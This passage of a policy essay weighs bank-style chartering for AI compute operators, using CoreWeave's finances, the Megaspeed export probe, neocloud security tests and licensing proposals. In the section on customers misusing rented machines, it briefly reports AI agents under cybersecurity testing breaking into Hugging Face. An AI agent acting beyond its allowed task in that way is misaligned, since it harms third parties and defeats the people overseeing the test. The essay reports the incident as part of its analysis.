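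Counting refusals would reveal little about how many banks strict screening prevents. From 1990 to 2010, the OCC received about 61 applications a year and approved 82 percent of them. From 2011 to 2024, it received 3.4 a year and approved 52 percent. Had it kept approving 82 percent, it would have approved about 14 more of the later applications, but it also received about 800 fewer applications than it would have at the earlier rate. Nobody can say how many of those 800 applications regulators deterred, because people who drop the idea of starting a bank rarely tell the government why.

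A charter for compute operators would have the same problem. The collapse in bank charter applications is visible only because the OCC has decades of figures. A government considering a compute charter could start counting new operators several years before the rules take effect. Afterwards, it could publish how many companies enquired or withdrew, and how many it refused.

Such a charter would probably also protect the hyperscalers. If it kept neoclouds out, or just made them less likely to enter, the hyperscalers would have less reason to cut prices or add capacity. Protection made banks more careful because a bank that failed would lose its future profits. A hyperscaler could easily survive the theft of a customer's AI model, so protection might make it similarly careful only if it could lose its licence for a serious lapse.

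## Who are the new compute operators, and what harm could they do?

The new operators of AI computing include specialist cloud companies, former bitcoin miners, at least one state-owned company and an AI developer that built its own clusters. They could do harm in four main ways. Thieves could steal a customer's AI model from a poorly secured cluster. Chips or computing time could reach users whom governments have barred. A customer could use rented machines to attack someone. An operator could also run out of money, or its systems could break down. No public data set appears to show whether new operators cause more of this harm than older ones.

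### CoreWeave's growth

CoreWeave is the easiest newcomer to describe because it is publicly listed and must publish accounts. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, the company dates from September 2017 and launched its cloud in 2020. Its revenue grew more than 300-fold in three years, from $16 million in 2022 (Fortune, 2025) to $5.1 billion in 2025. Managers expect at least $13 billion for 2026, according to Wheatley (2026) in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*.

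Operators usually measure their size in electrical power because it limits how many chips they can run. "Active" power is what they are running now, and "contracted" power also includes power they have signed for but not yet received. An essay in the magazine Palladium equates 1.2 gigawatts with the power needs of about a million homes, so CoreWeave's active power would supply roughly 1.4 million.

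The earlier figures below come mainly from CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) and the balance sheet it published in August (CoreWeave, 2026). Most of the later ones come from *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Active power | About 590 MW (September 2025) | Over 1,700 MW (September 2026) |
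| Contracted power | 2,900 MW (September 2025) | Over 4,600 MW (September 2026) |
| Quarterly revenue | $1.4 billion (Q3 2025) | $3.7 billion (Q3 2026) |
| Quarterly net loss | $110 million (Q3 2025) | $709 million (Q3 2026) |
| Debt | $21.4 billion (December 2025) | $46.9 billion (September 2026) |
| Microsoft's share of annual revenue | 62% (2024) | 67% (2025) |

CoreWeave nearly tripled its active power in a year and more than doubled its debt in nine months. It still got two thirds of its 2025 revenue from Microsoft, though its signed contracts suggest a broader mix of customers in the future. At the end of 2025, no customer accounted for more than 35 percent of its contracted work, down from 85 percent at the start of the year. That September, Meta had committed to spend up to $14.2 billion and OpenAI up to $6.5 billion.

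CoreWeave also depends on Nvidia, which makes all of its AI chips. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, expects customers and hardware partners such as Nvidia to provide most of the capital the company needs in 2027. A bank examiner would scrutinize a supplier that also provided funds, because it could push the company to buy more than it needs.

Some warnings in CoreWeave's annual report would also interest an examiner. The company has "material weaknesses" in its financial controls, meaning gaps serious enough that a large accounting error could go undetected. It warns that its systems may not keep up with its growth. After years of leasing data centres, it has also begun to develop its own, and it admits that it has little experience of doing so. Listed companies have to disclose what might go wrong, so such warnings are partly routine, but a material weakness is a specific defect.

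### Newcomers that publish less

Fluidstack is a private company that builds clusters for AI developers. In November 2025, Anthropic chose it as a partner for a $50 billion programme of American data centres. Fluidstack does not have to publish accounts like CoreWeave's, so outsiders can't easily tell how much it owes or how much it depends on one customer.

Other newcomers started in cryptocurrency. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates AI clouds, lists the entry of former crypto miners as a market trend. Miners already had large power connections, which are now scarce. Crusoe, for example, began by mining bitcoin with natural gas that oil producers would otherwise have burned off. It later developed the data-centre campus in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI, and borrowed $2.3 billion, then another $7.1 billion, to build it, according to Palladium.

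Saudi Arabia launched Humain in May 2025, and the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns it. A bank-style review of Humain's capital would probably show little, since the fund could rescue it. A regulator would learn more by asking who makes the company's decisions and who uses its chips.

xAI, now part of SpaceX, was an AI developer before it was an operator. It was founded in 2023 and had a cluster of about 100,000 Nvidia chips running in Memphis the following year. xAI built the cluster for its own models, so it had no outside customers to demand proof of good security.

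These companies have grown fast, but their ages differ. CoreWeave is nine years old and Humain is less than two, so a charter that applied only to companies under three years old would cover Humain but not CoreWeave.

### Stolen models

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for it and can try to remove its safeguards. Neither the developer nor a regulator can recall a stolen copy.

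CoreWeave told shareholders in a letter that nine of the ten leading model providers use its cloud. A single break-in at an operator like that could therefore expose more than one developer's work. There seems to be no public case of anyone stealing a leading model's weights from a neocloud, so the best evidence comes from tests.

SemiAnalysis published its harshest results in August 2026, in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026). The tests took four months and covered 32 clusters at 25 providers, according to Hedgehog's *SemiAnalysis Just Field-Tested Our Whitepaper. It Passed. Most Neoclouds Didn't*. Hedgehog also says the failures were widespread, though it has an interest in that finding because it had already published a paper on how to isolate customers from one another.

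Many of the problems the tests examined arise because customers share equipment. A cloud company often runs each customer's programs in a container, a software wrapper meant to keep them apart from everything else on the machine. In a "container escape", a program breaks out of the wrapper and may be able to reach other customers' files. AI clusters also move data quickly by bypassing the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can skip security checks the kernel would normally make. Nanos and colleagues also examined network rules, security keys and monitoring dashboards that several customers share.

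With faults like these, a thief could rent a few chips like any other customer and try to reach other customers' systems from the inside. An examiner could also rent a machine and test its defences directly. This is an advantage over banking, where an examiner can't find out whether a loan is good by taking one out.

SemiAnalysis also publishes a broader rating, ClusterMAX. SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works* describes ten criteria, including security, reliability and price. Analysts run real workloads on each provider's machines, read its technical documents and talk to its customers. The second edition covered 85 providers, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews*:

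| Tier | Providers |
|---|---|
| Platinum | 1 |
| Gold | 5 |
| Silver | 12 |
| Bronze | 19 |
| Other tiers | 48 |

Bronze is the lowest tier that SemiAnalysis recommends, so more than half the providers did not get a recommendation. SemiAnalysis could not test some of them, for instance because they were sold out or served only governments. Others lacked basic evidence of security, such as a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines a company's controls.

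ClusterMAX is probably the industry's closest equivalent to independent examination, but it would make a poor licensing test as it stands. SemiAnalysis rates providers against one another, and a company can reach the top tiers by offering features that others lack. Some provider would therefore still rank first even if the whole industry had weak security. Security is also only one of the ten criteria, so a high overall rating does not guarantee good security.

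An operator's security also depends on its landlord. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had equipment in 43 data centres, nearly all of them leased or licensed from other companies. It reviews those companies' security but warns that it can't ensure their measures are good enough. A regulator that inspected only the operator could miss the people who control physical access to the equipment.

### Chips for barred users

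The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and suspects that some buyers pass them on to users who are not allowed to have them. An investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the most prominent current case involving an operator.

The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department described the investigation in a joint statement on November 16. Commerce opened it in 2024 after noticing possible diversion, and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June 2025, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month, American export-control agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

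The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed and referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". Singapore police found no offence but gave Huang a warning and barred her from returning, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Investigations in Singapore continue.

If the suspicions are right, Megaspeed was able to operate for at least several months after officials became concerned, and they might have raised the same questions sooner if they had reviewed the company before it opened. If the suspicions are wrong, the company had spent about 17 months cut off from the leading maker of AI chips without being charged with a crime. A licensing system could be fairer in that situation, since the regulator would have to give reasons and the company could answer them. In its refusal letters, the OCC at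 least told Wise and bunq what they had done wrong.

Megaspeed is one of several cases. According to the joint statement, 17 defendants have been charged under the Trump administration in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. The statement doesn't break the defendants down by type of business, so it doesn't show how many were cloud companies.

Computing time is harder to track than chips. An inspector can visit a data centre and count the chips, but a barred user could be renting them from another country while every chip stays where it should be. To find that user, the inspector would need the operator's customer records and a way to check who was behind each account.

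### Customers who misuse rented machines

An operator can also do harm by renting to the wrong customer, or to a respectable one that loses control of its own software. The best-known recent incident, in July 2026, was of the second kind. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nanos and colleagues cover the incident in their article on neocloud security.

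No customer check would have stopped this, because OpenAI is one of the best-known companies in the industry and any cloud company would gladly have accepted it as a customer. Identity checks work better against more ordinary threats, such as a criminal who opens an account with stolen card details.

Operators can see how many chips a customer is using and how much traffic leaves the cluster. To monitor customers more closely, they would have to look inside customers' programs, which would give them access to the models they are supposed to protect. A regulator would therefore have to decide how much monitoring it wanted before it could criticise an operator for missing an attack.

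### Bankruptcy and breakdown

Money is where compute operators look most like banks. At the end of June 2026, CoreWeave had $5.0 billion of shareholders' equity and $77.1 billion of assets:

$$\frac{\$5.0\text{ billion}}{\$77.1\text{ billion}} \approx 6.5\%$$

A new national bank needs a capital ratio of at least 8 percent, and it can't count goodwill and most other intangible assets toward its capital. Without those assets, CoreWeave's ratio would be about 5 percent. The comparison is rough, because a chip under a five-year contract with Microsoft is a different kind of asset from a mortgage. Still, CoreWeave lost about $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so its equity would not last long without new money from investors.

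Interest is the main reason for the losses. CoreWeave paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter, more than double its adjusted operating income of $379 million. Its shares lost over 40 percent of their value in a month, and the yield on some of its bonds passed 16 percent, the return a new lender would demand for the same risk. The company ruled out new unsecured borrowing for now, and one analyst called it "structurally challenged" (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*).

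CoreWeave now relies more on customers for cash. By the end of June, they had paid about $9.7 billion for services it had not yet delivered. They added $2.1 billion in the next three months, which was more than the cash its operations generated. Intrator expected another $9 billion in prepayments and deposits soon afterwards.

These customers are like a bank's uninsured depositors. If CoreWeave failed, they could probably recover only part of their money unless their contracts gave them a claim on particular assets. They can't start a run by withdrawing their money overnight, but they could stop paying in advance, and the company would then have to find the cash elsewhere. But a customer like Microsoft can inspect the business before it pays, and has much more reason to do so than someone with $50,000 in an insured account.

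CoreWeave is not obviously about to fail. It had $132.5 billion of work under contract at the end of September, and its managers said prices rose about 25 percent in July and another 10 percent later in the quarter. Older chips were renting for 30 to 50 percent more than in the previous quarter, though sceptics had expected them to lose value quickly. If an operator went bankrupt in a market like this, a rival would probably want its clusters, but in a glut there might be no buyer.

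The Abilene project shows how quickly demand can change. OpenAI and Oracle planned to add nearly a gigawatt to the original 1.2 gigawatts, and according to Palladium the financing was in place. Then OpenAI revised its forecasts and the expansion collapsed. The date for fully powering the original site has slipped from March 2026 to as late as mid-2027. OpenAI still uses the main campus, so the damage so far is mostly delay, but an operator that had already bought the chips would have been in serious trouble.

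Machines can keep running after their operator goes bankrupt. Core Scientific, a large bitcoin miner, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022, kept operating and emerged in January 2024. It later agreed to house equipment for CoreWeave. A bitcoin miner's computers hold little that anyone would want to steal, but lenders who took over an AI cluster as collateral might end up with machines that still hold customers' models. The FDIC manages such a handover when a bank fails, while a compute operator would go through a bankruptcy court, whose main concern is creditors.

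Outages are more common than bankruptcies and usually less harmful. CoreWeave acknowledges that it and its landlords have had them. In some leased buildings it doesn't control the backup generators or fuel tanks, so in a power cut it may have to wait for the landlord. A customer training a model can often restart from a saved copy, but a hospital or bank that depends on an AI service for daily work can't simply wait.

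### Are young operators riskier?

Hyperscalers still own most of the world's AI computing power, and they have had serious failures despite their age. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business disrupted many popular websites and apps for much of a day. Neither incident involved a stolen AI model, but both affected far more people than a similar lapse at a small neocloud would have.

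The ratings don't clearly favour older firms either. In the first edition of ClusterMAX, published in 2025, CoreWeave ranked highest, while Amazon was rated Silver and Google Bronze, according to Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*. This is weak evidence about safety, because ClusterMAX mostly measures how good a service is for people training AI models. The weakest firms, many of them small, lacked even basic security certificates. The ratings suggest that newcomers vary widely, with some ahead of the hyperscalers and many well behind.

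DeYoung could follow thousands of new and established banks for 14 years. A similar study of compute operators would need each company's opening date and a full record of its breaches, diversions, outages and failures. Companies often keep breaches secret, and most newcomers have not been in business long enough to show what happens after five or ten years.

There are also too few established firms for a fair comparison. Suppose the four big cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle) were really as likely to fail as DeYoung's new banks, 23 percent of which failed. There would still be a good chance that none of them did:

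$$(1 - 0.23)^4 \approx 35\%$$

If all four survived, their record would therefore say little about whether old operators are safer than young ones.

Without data, the causes of each harm are a better guide to its timing. Financial trouble might well come late, as it does in banks. CoreWeave's average contract lasts about five years, so an operator can look healthy until its first big contracts expire and it must find new customers for ageing chips. Security is more likely to be worst at the start, when a company has few specialists and is rushing to get machines running. It could get worse again if the company adds sites faster than it can train people to guard them.

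That would make rapid growth a more useful warning sign than age. A three-year probation starting when CoreWeave launched its cloud in 2020 would have ended in 2023, when the company's revenue was $229 million, less than 5 percent of its revenue two years later.

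## Who screens compute operators now, and what licences have been proposed?

No federal agency decides whether a company is fit to run a large AI cluster before it builds one in the United States. American screening applies mainly to operators abroad, many of which need US government permission to receive advanced chips. Lenders, chip suppliers and large customers also run their own checks. Several proposals would license operators or require them to vet their customers, but none of the main ones includes a probation period for new operators. The leading bills in Congress focus on companies that develop AI models.

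### Pre-approved data centres abroad

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of advanced chips. In October 2024 it created the Data Center Validated End User programme, which lets an approved data centre receive chips without a separate licence for each export. The rule (Federal Register, 2024) applies to most countries where such chips need a licence, but not to those under an American arms embargo, such as China. It does not cover clusters inside the United States.

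An applicant has to submit a good deal of information, including:

- its current and potential customers, unless the law forbids disclosure
- any dealings with organisations on American blacklists
- who can enter the building or log in to the machines
- its cybersecurity plan, including how it logs activity and manages cloud customers' access
- how much computing power each intended use requires
- its network design, suppliers and plan for handling incidents

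The item on computing power most closely resembles a bank's business plan. If an applicant wanted ten times as many chips as its stated uses required, reviewers could ask who would use the rest.

Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments review the application. They consider the operator's record of complying with export rules and its ability to prevent misuse, and they may visit before deciding. The host government must also give assurances that the technology will be safe in its country. The listed factors don't include the operator's capital, its profits or whether its managers have run a data centre before, all of which a bank regulator would consider essential.

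BIS grants approval in a letter, with conditions tailored to the risk. BIS might bar certain people from the site or limit how much computing power the operator sells to customers from countries of concern. The operator must admit American inspectors and report every six months on its chips, its customers and how much each customer uses. Reports are due on January 15 and July 15, according to the Federal Register, so a customer who arrived on January 1 might not appear in one for six and a half months. BIS can change, suspend or revoke the approval.

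The operator must promptly report any material change but, unlike a new bank, generally doesn't have to wait for an answer. The data centre rule is stricter about location, since an operator can move chips only to another of its approved sites in the same country.

A company that is refused can still receive chips under ordinary export licences, whereas a refused bank can't open at all. The conditions also lapse if the chips stop needing a licence. The programme therefore depends on foreign operators wanting American chips, and it gives Washington no power over an American operator that uses its chips in the United States.

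### Is anyone using the programme?

BIS expected only about ten applications. It estimated that the paperwork would take 29.4 minutes per submission, which is too little time to describe a data centre's security. It took that figure from an existing system for all kinds of export forms.

In January 2025, BIS split the approvals into two types, universal and national, as part of a wider set of chip rules. According to the notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES*, an operator that owns its computing capacity could seek national approval after a review by several agencies. The White House said at the time that national approval would allow a company to buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years. This capped growth, which the 2024 rule had not done, but a good record would not have raised the cap.

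In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the wider rules and told officials not to enforce them. The data centre programme's status has been unclear since then. There seems to be no public record of an approved data centre. BIS said it would list approved sites by name and location in its regulations, so if it had approved many, they should appear there.

### The approvals for G42 and Humain

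On November 19, 2025, the US Commerce Department approved chip exports to two companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia. Each may buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server, 35,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts, or 4 percent of CoreWeave's active power in September 2026.

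The public knows little about the terms. Commerce said only that both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Pietsch (2025) reported the same day, in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, that BIS was "engaging" with the companies about those requirements and would monitor compliance. That wording may mean the details were still open when Commerce announced the approvals.

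The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) includes publishing the requirements among its policy options, as part of a clearer roadmap for exports to the Gulf. Bank regulators publish their conditions and black out the sensitive parts, as the FDIC did with the size of Erebor's capital call agreement. Commerce could do the same, so that other operators would know what standard they had to meet. It could reasonably withhold some details of a site's defences, since a full description would help a thief.

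Commerce gave Humain and G42 the same limit, although Humain was only about six months old at the time and G42 had existed since 2018. A bank regulator would probably have treated the younger company more cautiously, perhaps by releasing its chips in batches after inspections. Commerce may have done something like that privately, but nothing in the announcement suggests it.

### What lenders, suppliers and customers check

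Lenders examine compute operators to judge whether they will be repaid. In 2023 CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion with its Nvidia chips as collateral, in a deal led by the investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone. Lenders often pay out such loans in stages, as the borrower installs equipment and meets agreed conditions. They can refuse to release the next instalment if the borrower doesn't meet them, which makes the arrangement a little like a regulator's conditional approval.

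Lenders can also forgive a breach whenever that suits them. Before listing its shares in 2025, CoreWeave disclosed that it had broken some terms of a later loan of about $7.6 billion and that the lenders had waived the breaches. The waiver was probably sensible for everyone involved, since the company was growing and could pay. But a lender has no reason to be strict about a risk that falls on somebody else. If a thief copied a customer's model and the customer kept paying its bills, the loan might still be safe.

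Chip suppliers have more power over a young operator than most lenders do, because Nvidia can cut off a company that has no other source of comparable chips. It cut off Megaspeed in 2025, but only after the government had started asking questions.

Nvidia's checks on Megaspeed are now in dispute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg earlier in 2026 that Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips it shipped to Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged this claim at a hearing in December and later accused Huang of lying to Congress. Huang told lawmakers he had been unaware of chips going to China through Megaspeed. Outsiders have no inspection report to consult. A supplier is also a poor substitute for an independent examiner because it earns money from each chip it sells.

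Large customers have the best reason to care about security, since their own models are at risk. A leading AI developer can send its engineers to inspect a cluster, insist on machines that it doesn't share with anyone, and leave if the operator refuses, but a start-up renting eight chips for a weekend can't. The start-up also won't learn much from the developer's inspection, because the results are normally confidential and may concern a different building.

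A regulator could draw on these private checks, as the OCC does when it treats investors' willingness to fund a bank as a market test. But no private screener is responsible for the public, and each can limit its review to the part of the business that affects its own money.

### Microsoft's licensed data centres

Microsoft made the best-known proposal for licensing operators in May 2023, in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. It wanted government to license both the developers of highly capable AI models and the data centres that train and run them. To get a licence, a data centre operator would have to show adequate cybersecurity and physical security, a sound safety design and perhaps a system for complying with export controls. Microsoft favoured a new agency to run the scheme.

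Licensed operators would also have a continuing duty to know their customers, an idea Microsoft took from banking rules against money laundering. An AI system that controlled critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, would have to run in a licensed data centre that could shut the system down if its own controls failed.

Microsoft's blueprint tied the licence requirement for data centres to the models they are used for, and set no minimum size. This makes sense for safety but is awkward for operators, because a neocloud might not know when it builds a cluster whether a customer will later use it for a highly capable model.

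Microsoft would also have been among the companies best able to meet the requirements it proposed. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it does raise the question of how a new company would qualify. The blueprint included no provisional licence that would let a new company start small and earn permission to grow.

### ControlAI's threshold

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against developing superintelligent AI, proposed a much lower and more precise threshold. Its paper *A Narrow Path* (2024) called for a compute licence for operators with more than 10^17 FLOP per second. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on the kind of numbers that AI models use.

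Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, can do about 10^15 of these operations per second at a precision common in AI training. The threshold therefore corresponds to:

$$\frac{10^{17}}{10^{15}} = 100\text{ chips}$$

A hundred H100s fit into 13 standard servers and cost perhaps $3 million in 2024, so the licence would cover almost every neocloud and quite a few universities. With GB300s, which are about two and a half times as fast, an operator would reach the threshold with 40 chips. A fixed threshold covers ever smaller operators as chips improve.

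A cluster at the threshold would be hopeless for training a leading model. A White House order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. If the hundred chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed, which is a fairly typical rate, a run of that size would take:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 10^{17}} = 2.5 \times 10^{9}\text{ seconds} \approx 79\text{ years}$$

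But a hundred chips could probably run a stolen model for many users, so the threshold is easier to defend if the concern is misuse of models that are already trained.

The White House order also required companies to report clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, a thousand times ControlAI's figure. Reaching that threshold takes about 100,000 H100s, roughly the size of xAI's first cluster in Memphis. Humain's 35,000 GB300s would fall just short. The order required only reports, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

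The gap between the two thresholds partly reflects different aims. *A Narrow Path* set out to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, so a licence that discouraged new clusters would have served that purpose. Bank regulators want new banks to open and then survive. Anyone applying their system to compute would need a threshold high enough to exempt small operators.

### Making operators check their customers

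Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a lighter requirement in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Cloud companies could open without a licence, but they would have to identify customers who rented enough computing power to develop a frontier model (one of the most advanced), keep records on them and report high-risk ones to the government. Government and industry would set the computing-power threshold together and revise it as technology changed.

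One advantage over controlling chip sales is that a cloud company can cut off a customer the same day, whereas a government can't easily retrieve chips after they've been exported. But nobody would learn from the scheme whether the cloud company itself was secure or likely to go bankrupt.

Heim and seven co-authors, including Egan, gave operators a larger role in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). In their scheme, operators would secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers were doing and act against those who broke the rules. They argued that operators can learn a good deal without looking inside customers' programs and exposing their models. Information operators mostly have already can show how much computing a customer has used and whether it was for training a model or running one.

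Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, and runs them at 40 percent of top speed. From the rental record and an estimate of that rate, the operator can calculate the total:

$$10^4 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 2.6 \times 10^6 \approx 10^{25}\text{ operations}$$

The customer would still be well below the 10^26 operations at which the 2023 order required developers to report. But it could rent the same amount from each of ten operators, and no single operator would see that it had reached that threshold. Someone would have to add up the operators' reports, which is a good reason for a public agency to collect them. Customer checks also depend on operators being honest and competent, so they work best alongside some screening of the operators.

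### Licences and supervision for developers

Other proposals apply bank-like oversight to the companies that build AI models. A Lawfare article, *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, discussed how the law might require a licence to develop the most advanced models. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the lawyer Peter Wills argued for continuous supervision like that of banks. Supervisors would have regular access to a company's information and the discretion to act on what they found, without waiting for the company to break a detailed rule.

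Continuous supervision is attractive when the technology changes faster than the rules. Unlike probation, from which a new bank can earn lighter supervision, it would last for as long as a developer built frontier models. Supervisors would also need enough expert staff to challenge the company, which the OCC lacked at NextBank, a far simpler business.

### What the bills in Congress would require

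As of early December 2026, Congress was considering three serious bills on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues report that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. None appears to impose duties on a company just for renting out chips.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It set requirements that varied with an AI developer's size, including independent audits and reports of serious incidents. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or deployment, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally supported it so far.

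The July text could still have affected operators indirectly. It defined catastrophic risk to include the danger that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model would lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A developer that stored its model on a neocloud's machines would therefore have had reason to ask how well the neocloud guarded them.

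Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It comes closest to a licensing law, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. But each approval would cover a model rather than the company, so a neocloud could open a cluster of any size without one, and a developer with an excellent record would still have to apply again for its next advanced model.

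The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19 proposing civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A later discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the OCC keeps resident examiners at the largest banks. The evaluators would test models before the companies used them, even internally.

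The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or how many inputs it uses to build frontier models. Computing power is presumably one of those inputs, so the limit might become something like a leverage ratio, with a regulator deciding how much a company could expand given its safety record. This would affect xAI, which built clusters for its own models, but it would affect CoreWeave only if its customers had to buy less computing power. Most of the bill would take 18 months to come into force.

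An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require officials to send Congress a plan based on the results of a testing programme. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the plan must recommend licensing requirements and outline ways to monitor AI hardware continuously. The plan could eventually lead to rules for operators, but the bill requires only proposals.

The table compares the export programme with the main proposals.

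| Scheme | Who is covered | Size test | Main checks | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Validated End User | Data centres abroad | None stated | Security and customers before approval, then reports every six months and inspections | Commerce can suspend or revoke approval |
| Microsoft | Data centres for highly capable models | No figure | Security and safety design before licensing, customer checks afterwards | A new agency |
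| ControlAI | Operators of clusters | 10^17 FLOP per second | Licence required | National regulator |
| Egan and Heim | Cloud companies | Set by customers' computing use and revised over time | Records and reports on large customers | Cloud company cuts off the customer |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Developers | Spending on AI research | Audits and incident reports | Commerce can suspend a model |
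| MONITOR Act | Developers | Advanced models | Approval before release | Commerce can block a model |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers | Frontier models | Government tests before internal or outside use | Commerce can block a model |

None of these schemes gives newcomers a limited licence and closer supervision for a few years, then lifts both once they have a good record. Under the FRONTIER Act's tiers, a young company with a small research budget could face fewer duties than an old one with a large budget. That is fair if danger comes mainly from size, but bank regulators have found that inexperience is dangerous too, even though new banks are usually small.

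Probation would be easiest to add to the export programme. BIS already tailors its conditions to each data centre, so it could ask a new operator for monthly reports in the first year, or approve half its chips and release the rest after an inspection. BIS would not need a new law to do this, but the probation would cover only operators abroad.

### Should regulators leave operators alone?

Obernolte, a prominent supporter of regulating developers, said the FRONTIER Act "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). His co-sponsor Scott Franklin praised it for covering only a handful of companies. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, another supporter argued that tying coverage to research spending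 would spare smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. None of the three argued against licences for data centres in these statements, but their reasoning gives a regulator little reason to want them.

For AI models, there is a good argument for placing the duty on the developer instead of the operator. The developer knows what its model can do and can change it, while the operator may see only encrypted files and power use. The duty would also still apply if the model moved to another cloud company. A developer responsible for keeping its model safe can write security requirements into its contracts and refuse to use an operator that won't accept them. A separate licence for the operator might then add cost without much extra protection.

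The argument is weaker when no large developer is involved. A company that passes chips to barred users may never host a frontier model, and the customers who lose money when an operator goes bankrupt may be hospitals or small software firms. Even a large developer may accept poor security when computing power is scarce.

The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 offers a compromise. Under it, regulators can examine outside firms that perform certain services for banks as if the banks were doing the work themselves, but the firms don't need bank charters. Congress could similarly make developers responsible for their models and let the regulator inspect any cluster that held one. This would cover CoreWeave's work for leading developers without requiring every neocloud to get a licence. An operator would come under inspection when it won its first major AI developer as a customer, however long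 it had been in business.

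## What would a charter application for a compute cluster contain?

A compute operator could file much the same application as a new bank, with a business plan, details of its managers and owners, and evidence that the site is ready to open. An examiner could check much of it. The capital requirement would be the hardest part to adapt, because capital both absorbs a bank's losses and limits its growth, and no single requirement for a cluster would do both.

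Larkfield, an invented operator, is two years old and plans a 100-megawatt site with about 50,000 accelerators (AI chips). The chips and related equipment will cost $3 billion. Larkfield will borrow $2 billion of that, and its owners will supply the rest. It expects revenue of $1 billion a year, 80 percent of it from one AI developer. Larkfield's figures and the charter terms suggested for it are illustrations, and no agency has proposed them.

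### Which company applies?

Larkfield would probably not own everything on its site. A landlord might own the building and control the gates and backup generators. A subsidiary created for the loan might own the chips, which lenders could seize if the subsidiary stopped paying. Larkfield's engineers would run the machines, and the AI developer would run its model on them. A bank charter normally goes to the one company that takes deposits and makes loans, but here four companies would each control an important part of the operation.

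*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the legal entity that owns and operates data centres rather than on each building. It includes companies that build clusters for their own use, so that a developer can't escape the rules by supplying its own compute. This approach works well for a hyperscaler that owns its buildings and chips, but less well for Larkfield.

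The best applicant is probably the company whose staff hold the administrator passwords, in this case Larkfield, because those staff can copy a model or cut off a customer. The landlord and the chip owner could sign undertakings that the regulator can enforce against them directly. For example, the landlord would have to admit inspectors, and lenders that seized the chips would have to find an approved operator before restarting them.

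Bank regulators handle a simpler version of this problem when a new bank belongs to a larger group. The OCC asks the bank how much of its core staff and operations it will keep for itself, and can require a written agreement in which the parent promises to provide capital and cash. Larkfield should face the same questions if contractors do most of its work.

The regulator also can't rely on one of the companies to vouch for the others. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes a three-way "trust dilemma" in which users want privacy, model owners fear theft and sabotage, and operators fear malicious code from their customers.

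### The business plan

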